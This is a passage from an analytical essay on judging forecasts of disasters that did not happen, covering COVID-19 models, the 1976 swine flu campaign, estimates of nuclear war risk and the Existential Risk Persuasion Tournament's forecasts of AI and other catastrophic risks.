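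These are conditional forecasts, and only the one whose condition comes true can be graded. Britain went into lockdown a week later, so the forecast of 510,000 deaths can't be. On 25 March Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that British deaths were now unlikely to exceed 20,000, according to a news report quoted by Truth or Fiction (2020). The lower number assumed the new restrictions, though some commentators treated it as a retraction of the 510,000. This forecast could be graded, and it was too optimistic. Britain passed 20,000 deaths a month later and 40,000 in June.

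The longer-term figures also look optimistic in hindsight. Britain recorded about 160,000 deaths over the two years, more than in any of the simulations with strict measures. But actual policy did not closely match any of these simulations, and nobody had foreseen the more contagious variants or how soon vaccines would arrive.

Hausfather and his colleagues could correct Hansen's climate forecast for actual emissions because physicists can measure greenhouse gases independently of the climate model. Epidemiologists find a similar correction much harder because people avoid crowds when they hear that others are dying, so behaviour depends on the epidemic as well as on government orders. Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths* reports that researchers estimated the effect of the response by comparing actual deaths with the number their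 model gave for a Europe without restrictions. But if the model exaggerated deaths without restrictions, it exaggerated the lives saved by the same amount, so this estimate cannot confirm the original warning.

Places where the response failed provide better evidence. Peru recorded over 200,000 deaths by the end of 2021, about 0.6% of its population, despite an early lockdown and a younger population than Britain's. The 2.2 million deaths in the American simulation would have been about 0.7% of the US population. The comparison is rough because Peru's hospitals were badly short of oxygen, but it shows that losses on that scale were possible.

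Forecasters can easily abuse the excuse that their warning prevented the outcome it predicted, and Ioannidis and his co-authors feared that modellers would use it to explain away every error. The excuse is more believable when the forecaster said in advance what the forecast depended on and the response came early enough to make a difference. The Imperial team's forecast of 510,000 deaths meets both requirements. The forecast of 23,000 deaths in Georgia does not, because it assumed that the state would gradually relax its restrictions, and the state did relax them. Residents' caution may explain part of the gap, but is unlikely to explain a 25-fold error.

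A commenter on Gelman's article suggested labelling each forecast to show whether it assumes no change in policy or also predicts the policy. Forecasters could also estimate deaths with and without a policy response, and give the probability of a response. A team that expected 500,000 deaths without a response, 50,000 with one, and a 95% chance of a response would forecast 72,500 deaths on average. Critics could then grade the team's predictions of both the policy and the deaths.

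### The epidemic that did not come in 1976

In early 1976 a new influenza virus infected up to 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. It came from pigs and resembled the virus that experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic. Health officials reasoned that influenza could cross the country faster than they could vaccinate people, so waiting for a second outbreak might mean acting too late. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a campaign to vaccinate every American, and Congress provided $135 million.

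Vaccination began in October and reached more than 40 million people in ten weeks. No epidemic came. Officials suspended the campaign in December after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Researchers later estimated that the vaccine had caused about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or more than 400 in all.

The vaccination campaign does not explain why there was no epidemic, because the virus had disappeared from Fort Dix months before the first injections and did not spread in countries that vaccinated nobody.

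How far this counts against the warning depends on how probable the experts had said an epidemic was. If they gave it a 10% chance and sceptics gave it 1%, the experts put the probability of a quiet winter at 90% and the sceptics put it at 99%, so the quiet winter lowers an undecided person's confidence in the experts only from 50% to 48%. If the experts had given an epidemic an 80% chance, the same winter would lower that confidence to 17%. Privately, many of the experts thought a pandemic unlikely, and some put the chance as low as 2%. But they did not give the president a number, and the public heard something closer to a prediction. The quiet winter is therefore stronger evidence against the public message than against the experts' private judgment.

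Whether the decision was right depends partly on what else officials could have done. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the campaign for the government, criticised officials for combining the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to inject it. The government could have stockpiled the vaccine and waited for a second outbreak. In a pandemic, vaccinating everyone in advance might have saved 50,000 lives, while vaccinating from a stockpile might have saved 40,000, because some people would have received the vaccine too late. At a 10% chance of a pandemic, vaccinating in advance would have saved 1,000 more lives on average.

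By October, the Southern Hemisphere's winter had passed without an outbreak, and American doctors looking for the virus had not found it spreading. If a pandemic was on its way, the chance of such a quiet spring and summer might have been 5%. That evidence lowers the probability of a pandemic from 10% to about 0.6%, and the average advantage of vaccinating in advance to about 55 lives. Because the plan was to vaccinate the whole country, even a rare side effect could outweigh that benefit. Making the vaccine in the spring was a reasonable precaution, but by autumn officials had good reason to keep it in storage, even though no one yet knew about the side effect.

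## Nuclear war: what eight decades without one can show

In December 1960 the British writer C. P. Snow, who had trained as a chemist, warned a meeting of American scientists that if the nuclear arms race continued, some of the bombs were certain to go off within ten years. A year earlier he had said that scientists have "the future in their bones" (*Out of the Nuclear Shadow*, 2015). The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere, but the arms race continued. By 1970 China had acquired nuclear weapons and the world's stockpile had nearly doubled, yet no bomb had gone off except in tests.

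If near-certainty means a 95% chance over ten years, Snow's warning implied a risk of about 26% a year. Suppose a sceptic gave nuclear war a 10% chance over the same decade. A decade without nuclear war had a 5% chance on Snow's view and a 90% chance on the sceptic's, so it lowers an undecided reader's confidence in Snow's view from 50% to about 5%.

That shows Snow's timetable was wrong. But his reasoning was that if enough states build enough weapons, accident, folly or madness will eventually set one off. This is an argument that the risk is real, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is, or imply that war would come within ten years rather than three hundred. If the risk is 1% a year, the chance of a decade without nuclear war is about 90%, and the chance of war reaches 95% only after about 300 years.

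### Eighty-one quiet years

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the risk is p every year, the chance of n quiet years in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to 81 years. Its third column shows the updated beliefs of someone who initially thought the four rates equally likely.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 quiet years | Belief in this rate afterwards | Chance of war in the next 50 years |
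|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% | under 0.1% | over 99% |
| 3% | 8% | 6% | 78% |
| 1% | 44% | 31% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 64% | 5% |

Eight decades without a nuclear war are strong evidence against the high estimates of annual risk, but they barely distinguish 1% from 0.1%. Such a run is only about twice as likely at the lower rate, although the two rates imply very different futures. It would take about 330 years without a nuclear war, including those already passed, to favour 0.1% over 1% by twenty to one. As with rare pandemics, Brier scores would barely separate forecasters who gave these two rates.

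At a yearly risk of 3.6%, a run this long without nuclear war would have had a 5% chance, so statisticians would give 3.6% as the 95% upper bound. The probability that the true risk is below 3.6% also depends on what one believed beforehand, so it need not be 95%. The bound also depends on the starting date. The engineer Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, starts the era of nuclear deterrence in 1955, by which time both superpowers had nuclear weapons. Counting from then leaves 71 years and raises the bound to about 4.1%.

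All these figures assume that the risk is the same every year and that each year is independent of the others. Neither assumption is realistic. Hellman thinks the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis probably contained more than a tenth of all the risk in the 66 years he considered. He uses a constant rate anyway, because nobody knows when the next such month will come.

Suppose that the Cuban crisis had a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war and that every other year carried a risk of 0.1%. The chance of 81 years without nuclear war would be just over 61%. A steady risk of 0.6% a year gives almost the same figure, so we cannot use the record to distinguish between these two histories. But in the first, the risk next year is either very low or very high, depending on whether a crisis comes. A long run without nuclear war is evidence against a very high total risk over the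 period, but much weaker evidence about the risk now. Governments also learn from crises (Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963), and new weapons and new nuclear states can undo that progress.

### Near misses

Hellman compares each year to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. Every toss so far has landed tails, which reveals little about the chance of heads, but an observer who saw the coin teeter on its edge, as in a near miss, would learn more.

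He illustrates this with Concorde, which had no fatal crash before July 2000. In that crash a tyre burst, the fragments ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the aircraft down. The whole sequence had never happened before, but the first two steps had. Concorde's tyres had failed at 10 to 100 times the rate of those on slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. Engineers could have estimated the chances of the last two steps from fires on other aircraft.

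Researchers have looked for similar partial failures in nuclear history, and *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents that might have led to war. In the best known, during the Cuban crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one crew member, the captain believed war might have begun and ordered his men to arm the torpedo, but another officer talked him out of it. Hellman thinks 25% would be a reasonable estimate of the chance that the torpedo would be used, since one of the two officers wanted to fire it. But Baum and colleagues cite other accounts in which the submarine never came close to launching it. Even if the first account is right, two officers are a very small sample for estimating a probability.

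People who took part in the crisis disagreed just as widely. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war between one in three and even, his national security adviser McGeorge Bundy put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, saw no real risk of one. None of them knew about the torpedo, or that Soviet forces in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons ready to repel an invasion.

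The same incidents can also be read as evidence that safeguards work. *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* contrasts the view that the Cuban incidents were close calls with a Defense Department assessment that praised the armed forces' professional competence during the crisis. Historians also disagree. Baum and colleagues cite one study for the view that many incidents came quite close to nuclear war and another for the view that none since 1945 did.

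The list of 60 incidents gives some support to the more reassuring reading. If each had carried a 10% chance of war, the chance that all 60 would end peacefully would be about 0.2%. Even at 5% each, it would be under 5%. So the typical incident was probably not very dangerous, though a few may have been. But this calculation isn't enough to determine the yearly risk. With 60 incidents in about 70 years, a 1% chance of war in each would mean a yearly risk of nearly 1%, while a 0.1% chance would mean nearly 0.1%. The peaceful endings also aren't independent evidence, because they are the same years without nuclear war counted in another way.

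To tell luck from safety, an analyst has to count the barriers that remained when an incident stopped. If a radar operator reports a missile and a second radar shows nothing, the system has worked as designed, and further checks would have followed. By contrast, when an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace on 27 October 1962, the American fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear missiles instead of their usual ones. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Hellman quotes, observed that the only remaining control over those weapons was the discipline of individual pilots. Soviet fighters never reached the spy plane, but that was luck and not the result of American safeguards.

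### Multiplying the steps to war

Analysts use near misses mainly to estimate the early steps in a chain of events. Hellman's 2008 model, as Baum and colleagues describe it, covers a war between Russia and the United States that grows out of a crisis like the one over Cuba:

yearly risk = rate of triggering events × P₁ × P₂ × P₃

P₁ is the chance that a triggering event becomes a major crisis, P₂ the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and P₃ the chance that this use grows into full-scale war. From history, Hellman took a rate of 0.06 triggering events a year and a P₁ of 0.33. He had no historical cases for the last two steps, so he let each probability range from 0.1 to 0.5. The resulting chance of full-scale war is between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. The highest figure is 25 times the lowest, entirely because of the two steps that nobody has observed. The other two numbers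 are also uncertain because they rest on only three triggering events, and Baum and colleagues point out that there could easily have been five, or none.

Hellman now prefers a simpler argument, which leads him to estimate the risk of nuclear war at about 1% a year, with a range from a third of a percent to 3%. He rules out 10% because the world has gone so long without a nuclear war. He also rules out 0.1%, because at that rate we should expect about a thousand years without one, yet that period would include some fifteen crises like the Cuban one, at least one of which would probably end in nuclear war. But the case against 0.1% depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was. With one such crisis every 66 years, Kennedy's odds imply a yearly risk of 0.5% to 0.8%, while Bundy's imply about 0.015%, well below the 0.1% that Hellman rules out.

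A fault tree extends this method to several chains of events that end in the same disaster. Barrett and two colleagues built one in 2013 for a war that starts by mistake. In the American procedure they modelled, a false alarm must pass through three increasingly senior conferences, the last including the president, before anyone can order a launch. They put alarms during a crisis on a separate branch from alarms in calm times, and a simple example shows why. Suppose an alarm passes each of the three stages with probability 0.01 in calm times and 0.2 in a crisis, and a tenth of alarms occur in crises. About one alarm in 1,250 then leads to war. An analyst who used the average probability at each stage, 0.029, would get one in 41,000, which is far too low because the safeguards tend to fail together in a crisis.

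The other weakness of fault trees is that they omit whatever the analyst did not think of. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) says that a reliable analysis must in principle include every path to the outcome. Baum and colleagues' tree has 14 scenarios, and they declined to calculate a total probability from it because too many of the inputs would be guesses.

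### Asking the experts

Analysts usually fill the gaps with judgment. In *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that experts' opinions are often the only information available for some parts of the problem. The committee also thought that comparing the risk under different policies may be more useful to officials than a figure for the overall risk, which it said may have little or no relevance to policy. Unlike earthquakes, governments respond to forecasts, and their decisions change the risk that analysts are trying to measure.

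The largest survey of such opinions is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. In spring 2024 the researchers asked 110 specialists in nuclear policy and 41 superforecasters for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. To qualify, the specialists needed at least five years' experience, or two years and a relevant graduate degree.

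| Group | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 110 specialists | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| 41 superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| 401 members of the public | 10% | 1% to 35% |

Participants who gave high figures pointed to current conflicts, the spread of nuclear weapons and the decay of arms control treaties, while those who gave low figures pointed to the absence of nuclear war since 1945 and leaders' strong reasons to avoid mutual destruction. Few participants came from Russia, China or the Koreas, a serious gap in a study of what those governments might do.

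Past experience does not show which group is right. The specialists' median corresponds to a yearly risk of roughly 0.25% and the superforecasters' to roughly 0.05%, and 81 years without a catastrophe are only 1.2 times as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one. Waiting will not help much either, because if 2045 arrives without a catastrophe, an undecided reader's confidence in the superforecasters should rise only from 50% to 51%. A catastrophe would favour the specialists by five to one.

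Williams and colleagues recount that in 2005 Senator Richard Lugar asked 79 security experts about the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, and the median answer was 20%. No attack occurred in that time. A reader who had been equally confident in the experts' estimate and a sceptic's estimate of 2% would then lower their confidence in the experts only from 50% to 45%.

Williams and colleagues therefore looked for earlier signs by asking how events that might happen by 2030 would change the forecast for 2045. The median specialist gave a 5% chance to fighting between Russia and the United States that kills more than 500 people in a year, and said it would roughly triple the risk of catastrophe. After five years without such fighting, someone with exactly those views would lower their forecast of catastrophe from 5% to about 4.5%. The questions will therefore be informative mainly if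 something terrible happens. Even then, participants disagreed about how some events would change the risk. About half the specialists would raise their forecast after an accidental nuclear explosion, but roughly 15% of participants would lower theirs, because the shock might push governments to make their weapons safer.

The researchers also scored participants on how well they predicted the specialists' median answers, because the actual outcomes will not be known for decades. This is a different skill from predicting whether a war will start. Specialists who were worst at guessing their colleagues' median for the catastrophe gave it a median chance of 25%, compared with 2% among the best guessers. That may mean the most alarmed specialists have poorer judgment, or only that people tend to assume others share their views.

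Narrower questions have not produced more agreement. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025), in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, gathered 36 experts and skilled forecasters in three workshops in 2024. In each workshop, participants considered four imaginary crises set in 2029, involving the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Every crisis began with 25 deaths, and participants estimated the chance that it would escalate from each stage to the next, up to a nuclear attack on an American state. Their estimates differed enormously, and the discussions showed that much of the difference came from disagreement about how escalation works, including whether the way a crisis begins affects how it continues. Participants generally thought the most likely first use of a nuclear weapon was a demonstration or test, so a forecast of "nuclear use" may mean something far less deadly than the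 catastrophe in Williams and colleagues' survey.

Forecasters with good records on other questions have also disagreed widely about nuclear risk. Kwong and colleagues report that in March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in London from a Russian nuclear weapon during the following month. The highest estimate was four million times the lowest. In *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, another project, forecasters put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35%. No such war began, but that outcome had a 99.65% chance even if the forecast was exactly right.

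Officials nevertheless act on such numbers. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, US intelligence agencies believed in autumn 2022 that there was a 50% chance President Putin would order a tactical nuclear strike if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. American diplomats then campaigned to warn Moscow against a strike. The Russian troops withdrew in November before anyone could encircle them, so nobody can score that forecast.

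### What survivors can see

Some scholars argue that the quiet record is less reassuring than even these calculations suggest, because people can only look back on histories that they survived. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) sets out this bias in a simple model, using asteroid impacts as its example. Suppose a catastrophe has probability P, and if it happens, observers exist afterwards with probability Q. Among the histories that contain observers, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

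PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening and observers have a 10% chance of surviving it, only 9% of the histories with surviving observers include the catastrophe. People who estimated its probability from their own past would therefore tend to put it far too low. If nobody could survive it, no observers would ever find one in their past, however likely it was. Geologists can partly correct for this when estimating the risk of asteroid impacts by counting craters on the Moon, where impacts didn't threaten our ancestors, but nuclear historians have no equivalent record.

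Baum and colleagues mention this bias as a reason to think the risk of nuclear war is higher than its historical frequency suggests, but that reasoning holds only for wars that would leave few or no observers. A nuclear war that killed 10 million people would leave more than 99% of humanity alive to observe it, so the absence of such a war since 1945 is ordinary evidence about its probability. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) similarly treats the bias as negligible in data on armed conflict before 1960, when no war was likely to affect all of mankind, and as a greater concern since.

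The bias is harder to dismiss for extinction, but philosophers disagree about what follows from it. On one view, people alive today were bound to find that humanity had survived, so its survival is no evidence about the risk. John Leslie's firing squad example suggests otherwise. A prisoner who survives fifty marksmen firing at him has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could not have observed his own death.

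Counting planets makes the objection more precise. Suppose there are 2,000 equally populated planets, 1,000 with an extinction risk of 1% a year and 1,000 with a risk of 0.1%. After 81 years, about 443 of the first group and 922 of the second still have inhabitants. If all the survivors guess that they live on one of the safer planets, about two-thirds of them are right. Survival is therefore evidence of safety, with the same likelihood ratio of about 2 as before.

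That answer treats each person as a random draw from all the survivors. *How to Select Observers* (2020) shows that the bias tends to appear when someone first picks a world and then an observer within it, and to disappear when observers are drawn directly from the whole population. Anyone who claims or denies that the bias applies therefore has to say which procedure describes their own situation, and there is no agreed way to decide.

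For nuclear war, the disagreement matters less than its difficulty suggests. It is over whether 81 years of survival favour an extinction risk of 0.1% a year over one of 1% by a factor of two or not at all, and even a factor of two is weak evidence. For a war that killed half of humanity, even the view that gives the bias the most weight lowers that factor only to about 1.6.

Better evidence about extinction has to come from studying the mechanism that might cause it. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere and block sunlight for years, ruining harvests. The theory depends on soot absorbing sunlight, warming the air around it and so rising higher. According to the National Academies, scientists have observed this above large wildfires, where the soot stayed aloft for weeks or months. The observation supports one step of the argument, but it does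 not show how much soot a burning city would produce or how many people would survive the hunger that followed.

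## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its first scored results

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, two years before it surveyed nuclear specialists and superforecasters. The tournament was larger than the survey and covered artificial intelligence, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Its organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views about human extinction could persuade each other, and whether people who forecast the next few years well think extinction more or less likely than people who forecast them badly.

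The tournament had 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, says that about 500 people applied to take part as experts and that research assistants judged from their work whether they qualified. The tournament asked more about AI than about climate change, so the organisers recruited more experts on AI than on climate change.

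Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts. In the last stage, every team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Everyone had to answer the questions about catastrophe and extinction, plus a random selection from 45 questions about nearer-term topics such as AI progress and energy prices.

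The organisers set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 to the people with the most accurate short-run forecasts under a proper scoring rule. They also gave cash prizes to participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful.

### The long-run estimates

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. That is about 800 million people, eighty times the threshold in the later nuclear survey. Extinction meant a world population below 5,000. The table gives median probabilities by 2100. The rows for all causes use forecasts from every expert, while the other rows use only those from specialists in that cause.

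| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |

The groups agreed about natural causes such as asteroids, whose frequency both could estimate from the past. Both put the chance at about 0.004%. Karger takes this as a sign that the experts weren't giving high numbers for everything.

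People who gave high estimates for one man-made risk tended to give high estimates for the others too. They may have thought that AI would make pandemics and wars more likely, or that the world is generally fragile. They may also just have been gloomy. Karger doesn't think the data can separate these explanations.

Other researchers already rely on the estimates. Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls them the gold standard for estimating future biological catastrophes. Karger notes that some of the paper's conclusions about whether faster science is worth its dangers depend on which group Clancy believes.

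### Scoring by predicting other people's forecasts

A bonus paid in 2100 would not motivate a forecaster in 2022, so the organisers used a method that Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had developed in *Reciprocal Scoring* for questions without a checkable answer. On each long-run question, participants first stated their own belief, for which they received no reward. They then predicted how the superforecasters and the experts would each answer. The organisers could immediately compare those predictions with the groups' actual answers and reward the people who came closest.

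The reasoning is that someone who has to guess a careful group's answer without seeing it does best by working out the answer carefully. Karger and his co-authors illustrate this with three forecasters who win a prize only if they all predict the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say zero and win without any work. But if one always does serious research and the others know this, they can match her only by doing the research too.

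The example also assumes that people who research the question properly will reach the same answer. This is doubtful for pandemic deaths over a century, and it was plainly false for extinction by AI, since the specialists' and superforecasters' final estimates differed by a factor of eight.

In the mathematical version, a forecaster cares both about the truth and about matching the group. Her best answer is a weighted average:

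forecast = (a × her own estimate + p × the group average she expects) / (a + p)

Here a is how much she cares about the truth and p is how much she cares about the prize. If she thinks the risk is 10%, expects the group to say 1%, and cares equally about the truth and the prize, she should report 5.5%. She reports her true estimate only if she expects the group to agree with her. The tournament avoided this blending by asking people separately for their own estimates and their predictions of the group's, so the prize did nothing to make their own estimates more careful. The table above shows those unpaid estimates.

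The method also cannot detect an error that everyone shares. The model assumes that each forecaster's information is centred on the truth, so that individual mistakes cancel out. If the real chance of extinction by AI were 5%, the prize for predicting the superforecasters' answer would still go to whoever said 0.38%. Similarly, a specialist who knows something the group doesn't is rewarded for ignoring it. Karger and his co-authors propose using large teams to limit this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). Large teams help when the fact is in an obscure article, but they help less when the specialist's advantage is an understanding of AI that takes years to acquire.

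A June 2021 experiment tested the method on 1,284 members of the public, who forecast things like COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather on the last day of the month. One group competed for prizes based on the outcomes, a second competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and a third knew that nobody would score them. Their median scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively, where lower scores mean smaller errors. On a second measure, which used whole ranges of possible values, forecasters paid for matching did slightly worse than those paid for accuracy. The experiment is good evidence that predicting superforecasters makes people try harder. But superforecasters have proven skill on questions a few weeks ahead, so matching them was bound to bring people closer to the truth, and nobody knows whether it would do so on a question about 2100.

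The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every cause. The nuclear specialists later showed the same pattern, and in both cases it is unclear whether greater worry reflects poorer judgment. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was.

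### Four months of argument

Participants wrote more than five million words, and almost nobody changed their mind. Forecasts of extinction by AI moved the most. The median among AI specialists fell from 6% to 3%, while the median among superforecasters fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the ratio only narrowed from twelvefold to eightfold. Karger puts little weight even on that change, because the news about AI was changing at the time. Dropout also makes any change harder to measure, and a commenter on the institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

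Participants could give poor reasons for their positions and still keep them. Karger recalls an exchange in which an expert based a forecast on figures from a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. The discussion ended there. Some participants blamed the format, in which people typed comments to mostly anonymous teammates and could wait more than a week for a reply.

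Karger and his co-authors (2025) offer a less charitable explanation. Participants should have moved towards each other as they exchanged evidence if they weighed it by Bayes' theorem, but not if they mainly looked for support for what they already believed, especially when no outcome would embarrass them. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. Someone can sincerely expect a normal decade followed by a disaster, as Yudkowsky told Christiano he did.

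### The first 38 outcomes

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved (a count that apparently treats each date and sub-question separately). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts on these 38 questions, which concerned biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

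Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three standard tests and at the mathematical olympiad, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. MATH contains competition math problems, MMLU contains exam questions in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long passages of text.

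| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The experts' figure for the olympiad is close to the 8% Christiano gave in the forecast he lost to Yudkowsky. The last column is a likelihood ratio in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. If the four results were independent, together they would favour that view by about 65 to 1. They probably were not independent, because language models improved faster than expected at many things at once, so the real figure is much lower.

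By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in green technology, experts more than superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million, sixty times the actual amount.

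The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Over all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance between the 50th and the 57th percentile. The experts would probably have come out ahead if there had been more questions on AI and fewer on energy, so the near-tie is partly a result of which questions were asked.

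Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or around the 3rd percentile. But the typical participant failed to beat two rules that need no judgment, which were to predict that nothing will change and to extend the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Taleb's warning about perfect records in quiet years applies to both rules.

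The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecast, because pooling partly cancels errors in opposite directions. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend. Pooling can't remove an error that most participants make in the same direction, as they did on AI.

### Why accuracy did not predict views about extinction

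The institute also sorted participants into quarters by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of risk by 2100. The most accurate quarter was not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So the tournament's record gives no reason to prefer either the superforecasters' 0.38% or the specialists' 3% over the other.

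Karger had expected this a year earlier. He said in the interview that it was "completely wishful thinking" to suppose that two years of results would show who was right.

One possible cause is that the tournament had too few questions. It takes about 100 to tell a skilled forecaster from a lucky one, according to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, an article in the newsletter Telling the Future by a member of the original Good Judgment Project. The tournament had 38 outcomes, several of them closely related, and many participants had forecast only some of them. With 169 people, a measured correlation also has a margin of error of about 0.15. If luck caused 70% of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.27 would appear as about 0.15, barely distinguishable from zero. The result is therefore better evidence against a strong link between accuracy and views about risk than against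 a modest one.

The risk estimates are also noisy. In a separate survey, members of the public gave a median chance of 5% to human extinction by 2100 and 2% to extinction caused by AI. When the researchers showed them the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning, the medians fell to one in 15 million and one in 30 million. One of the institute's employees thought this would affect experts and superforecasters less. That is plausible, but the institute had not tested it as of 2024. If some of the difference between 0.3% and 3% reflects how people use small percentages, it would hide any connection between risk estimates and accuracy.

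The participants were mostly capable people, and if their skill varied little, that would also weaken the correlation. But the public survey suggests that a wider range of skill might not have strengthened it. Members of the public forecast far worse than either group, yet their 2% estimate for extinction by AI (made before they saw the rare events) lay between the superforecasters' estimate and the specialists'.

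The best-supported explanation is that the short-run questions had little to do with the danger. Before the outcomes were known, the researchers had compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried. The two groups' median forecasts on the short-run questions were very similar, so even a thousand more such questions would not separate them. The price of hydrogen has no bearing on whether AI will kill everyone. But even the AI questions were about what the systems could do, while the participants disagreed more about whether people could control them and whether governments would respond in time.

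The AI results bear on one part of the argument, which is how soon powerful AI will arrive. In the institute's analysis of the AI forecasts, superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction by AI, to about 1%, when they assumed that AI would match or transform human work by 2070. A superforecaster who concluded from these misses that such AI was coming early would therefore move closer to the specialists' estimate of 3%, but would still be at only about a third of it.

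It is also possible that skill on short-run questions doesn't carry over to questions about the end of the century. A correlation of zero is compatible with this, but it would also appear if skill carried over perfectly and the truth lay in the middle of the range of forecasts. Suppose the real risk is 1%, the best forecasters all say 1%, and the worst are split evenly between 0.1% and 10%. The best forecasters would then be right, but no more or less worried on average than the worst. A better test would be whether the most accurate participants agree with each other more than the rest do. If they are as divided as everyone else, their skill probably isn't helping them forecast extinction.

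### Objections to the participants and the payments

Some critics think the superforecasters knew too little about AI for their estimates to count. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, recalled that many of his colleagues suspected recent progress was more of the hype that had ended in disappointment before. One of them considered how an AI could ever understand causes a great mystery, until McCluskey pointed him to existing work on it. The outcomes partly support the critics, since the superforecasters gave the four AI results an average probability of 9.7%, while the experts gave them 24.6%.

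Defenders of the superforecasters answer that an AI could cause extinction only by winning some kind of struggle with humanity, and that people who build language models have no special knowledge of conflict. They also note that the superforecasters could read the surveys of AI experts and were unconvinced. Both are reasonable reasons to consider the superforecasters' views on what happens after powerful AI exists, but neither excuses their misjudgment of how fast AI was improving.

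Other critics complain of the opposite bias among the experts. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Karger accepts that the experts were a convenience sample of people willing to spend months on the project, and says self-selection may have worked in both directions. The experts most worried about a danger may have been too busy trying to prevent it to take part, while three superforecasters told him they were staying away because they thought the risks were not real. He is somewhat reassured that the experts' figures resemble those in earlier surveys.

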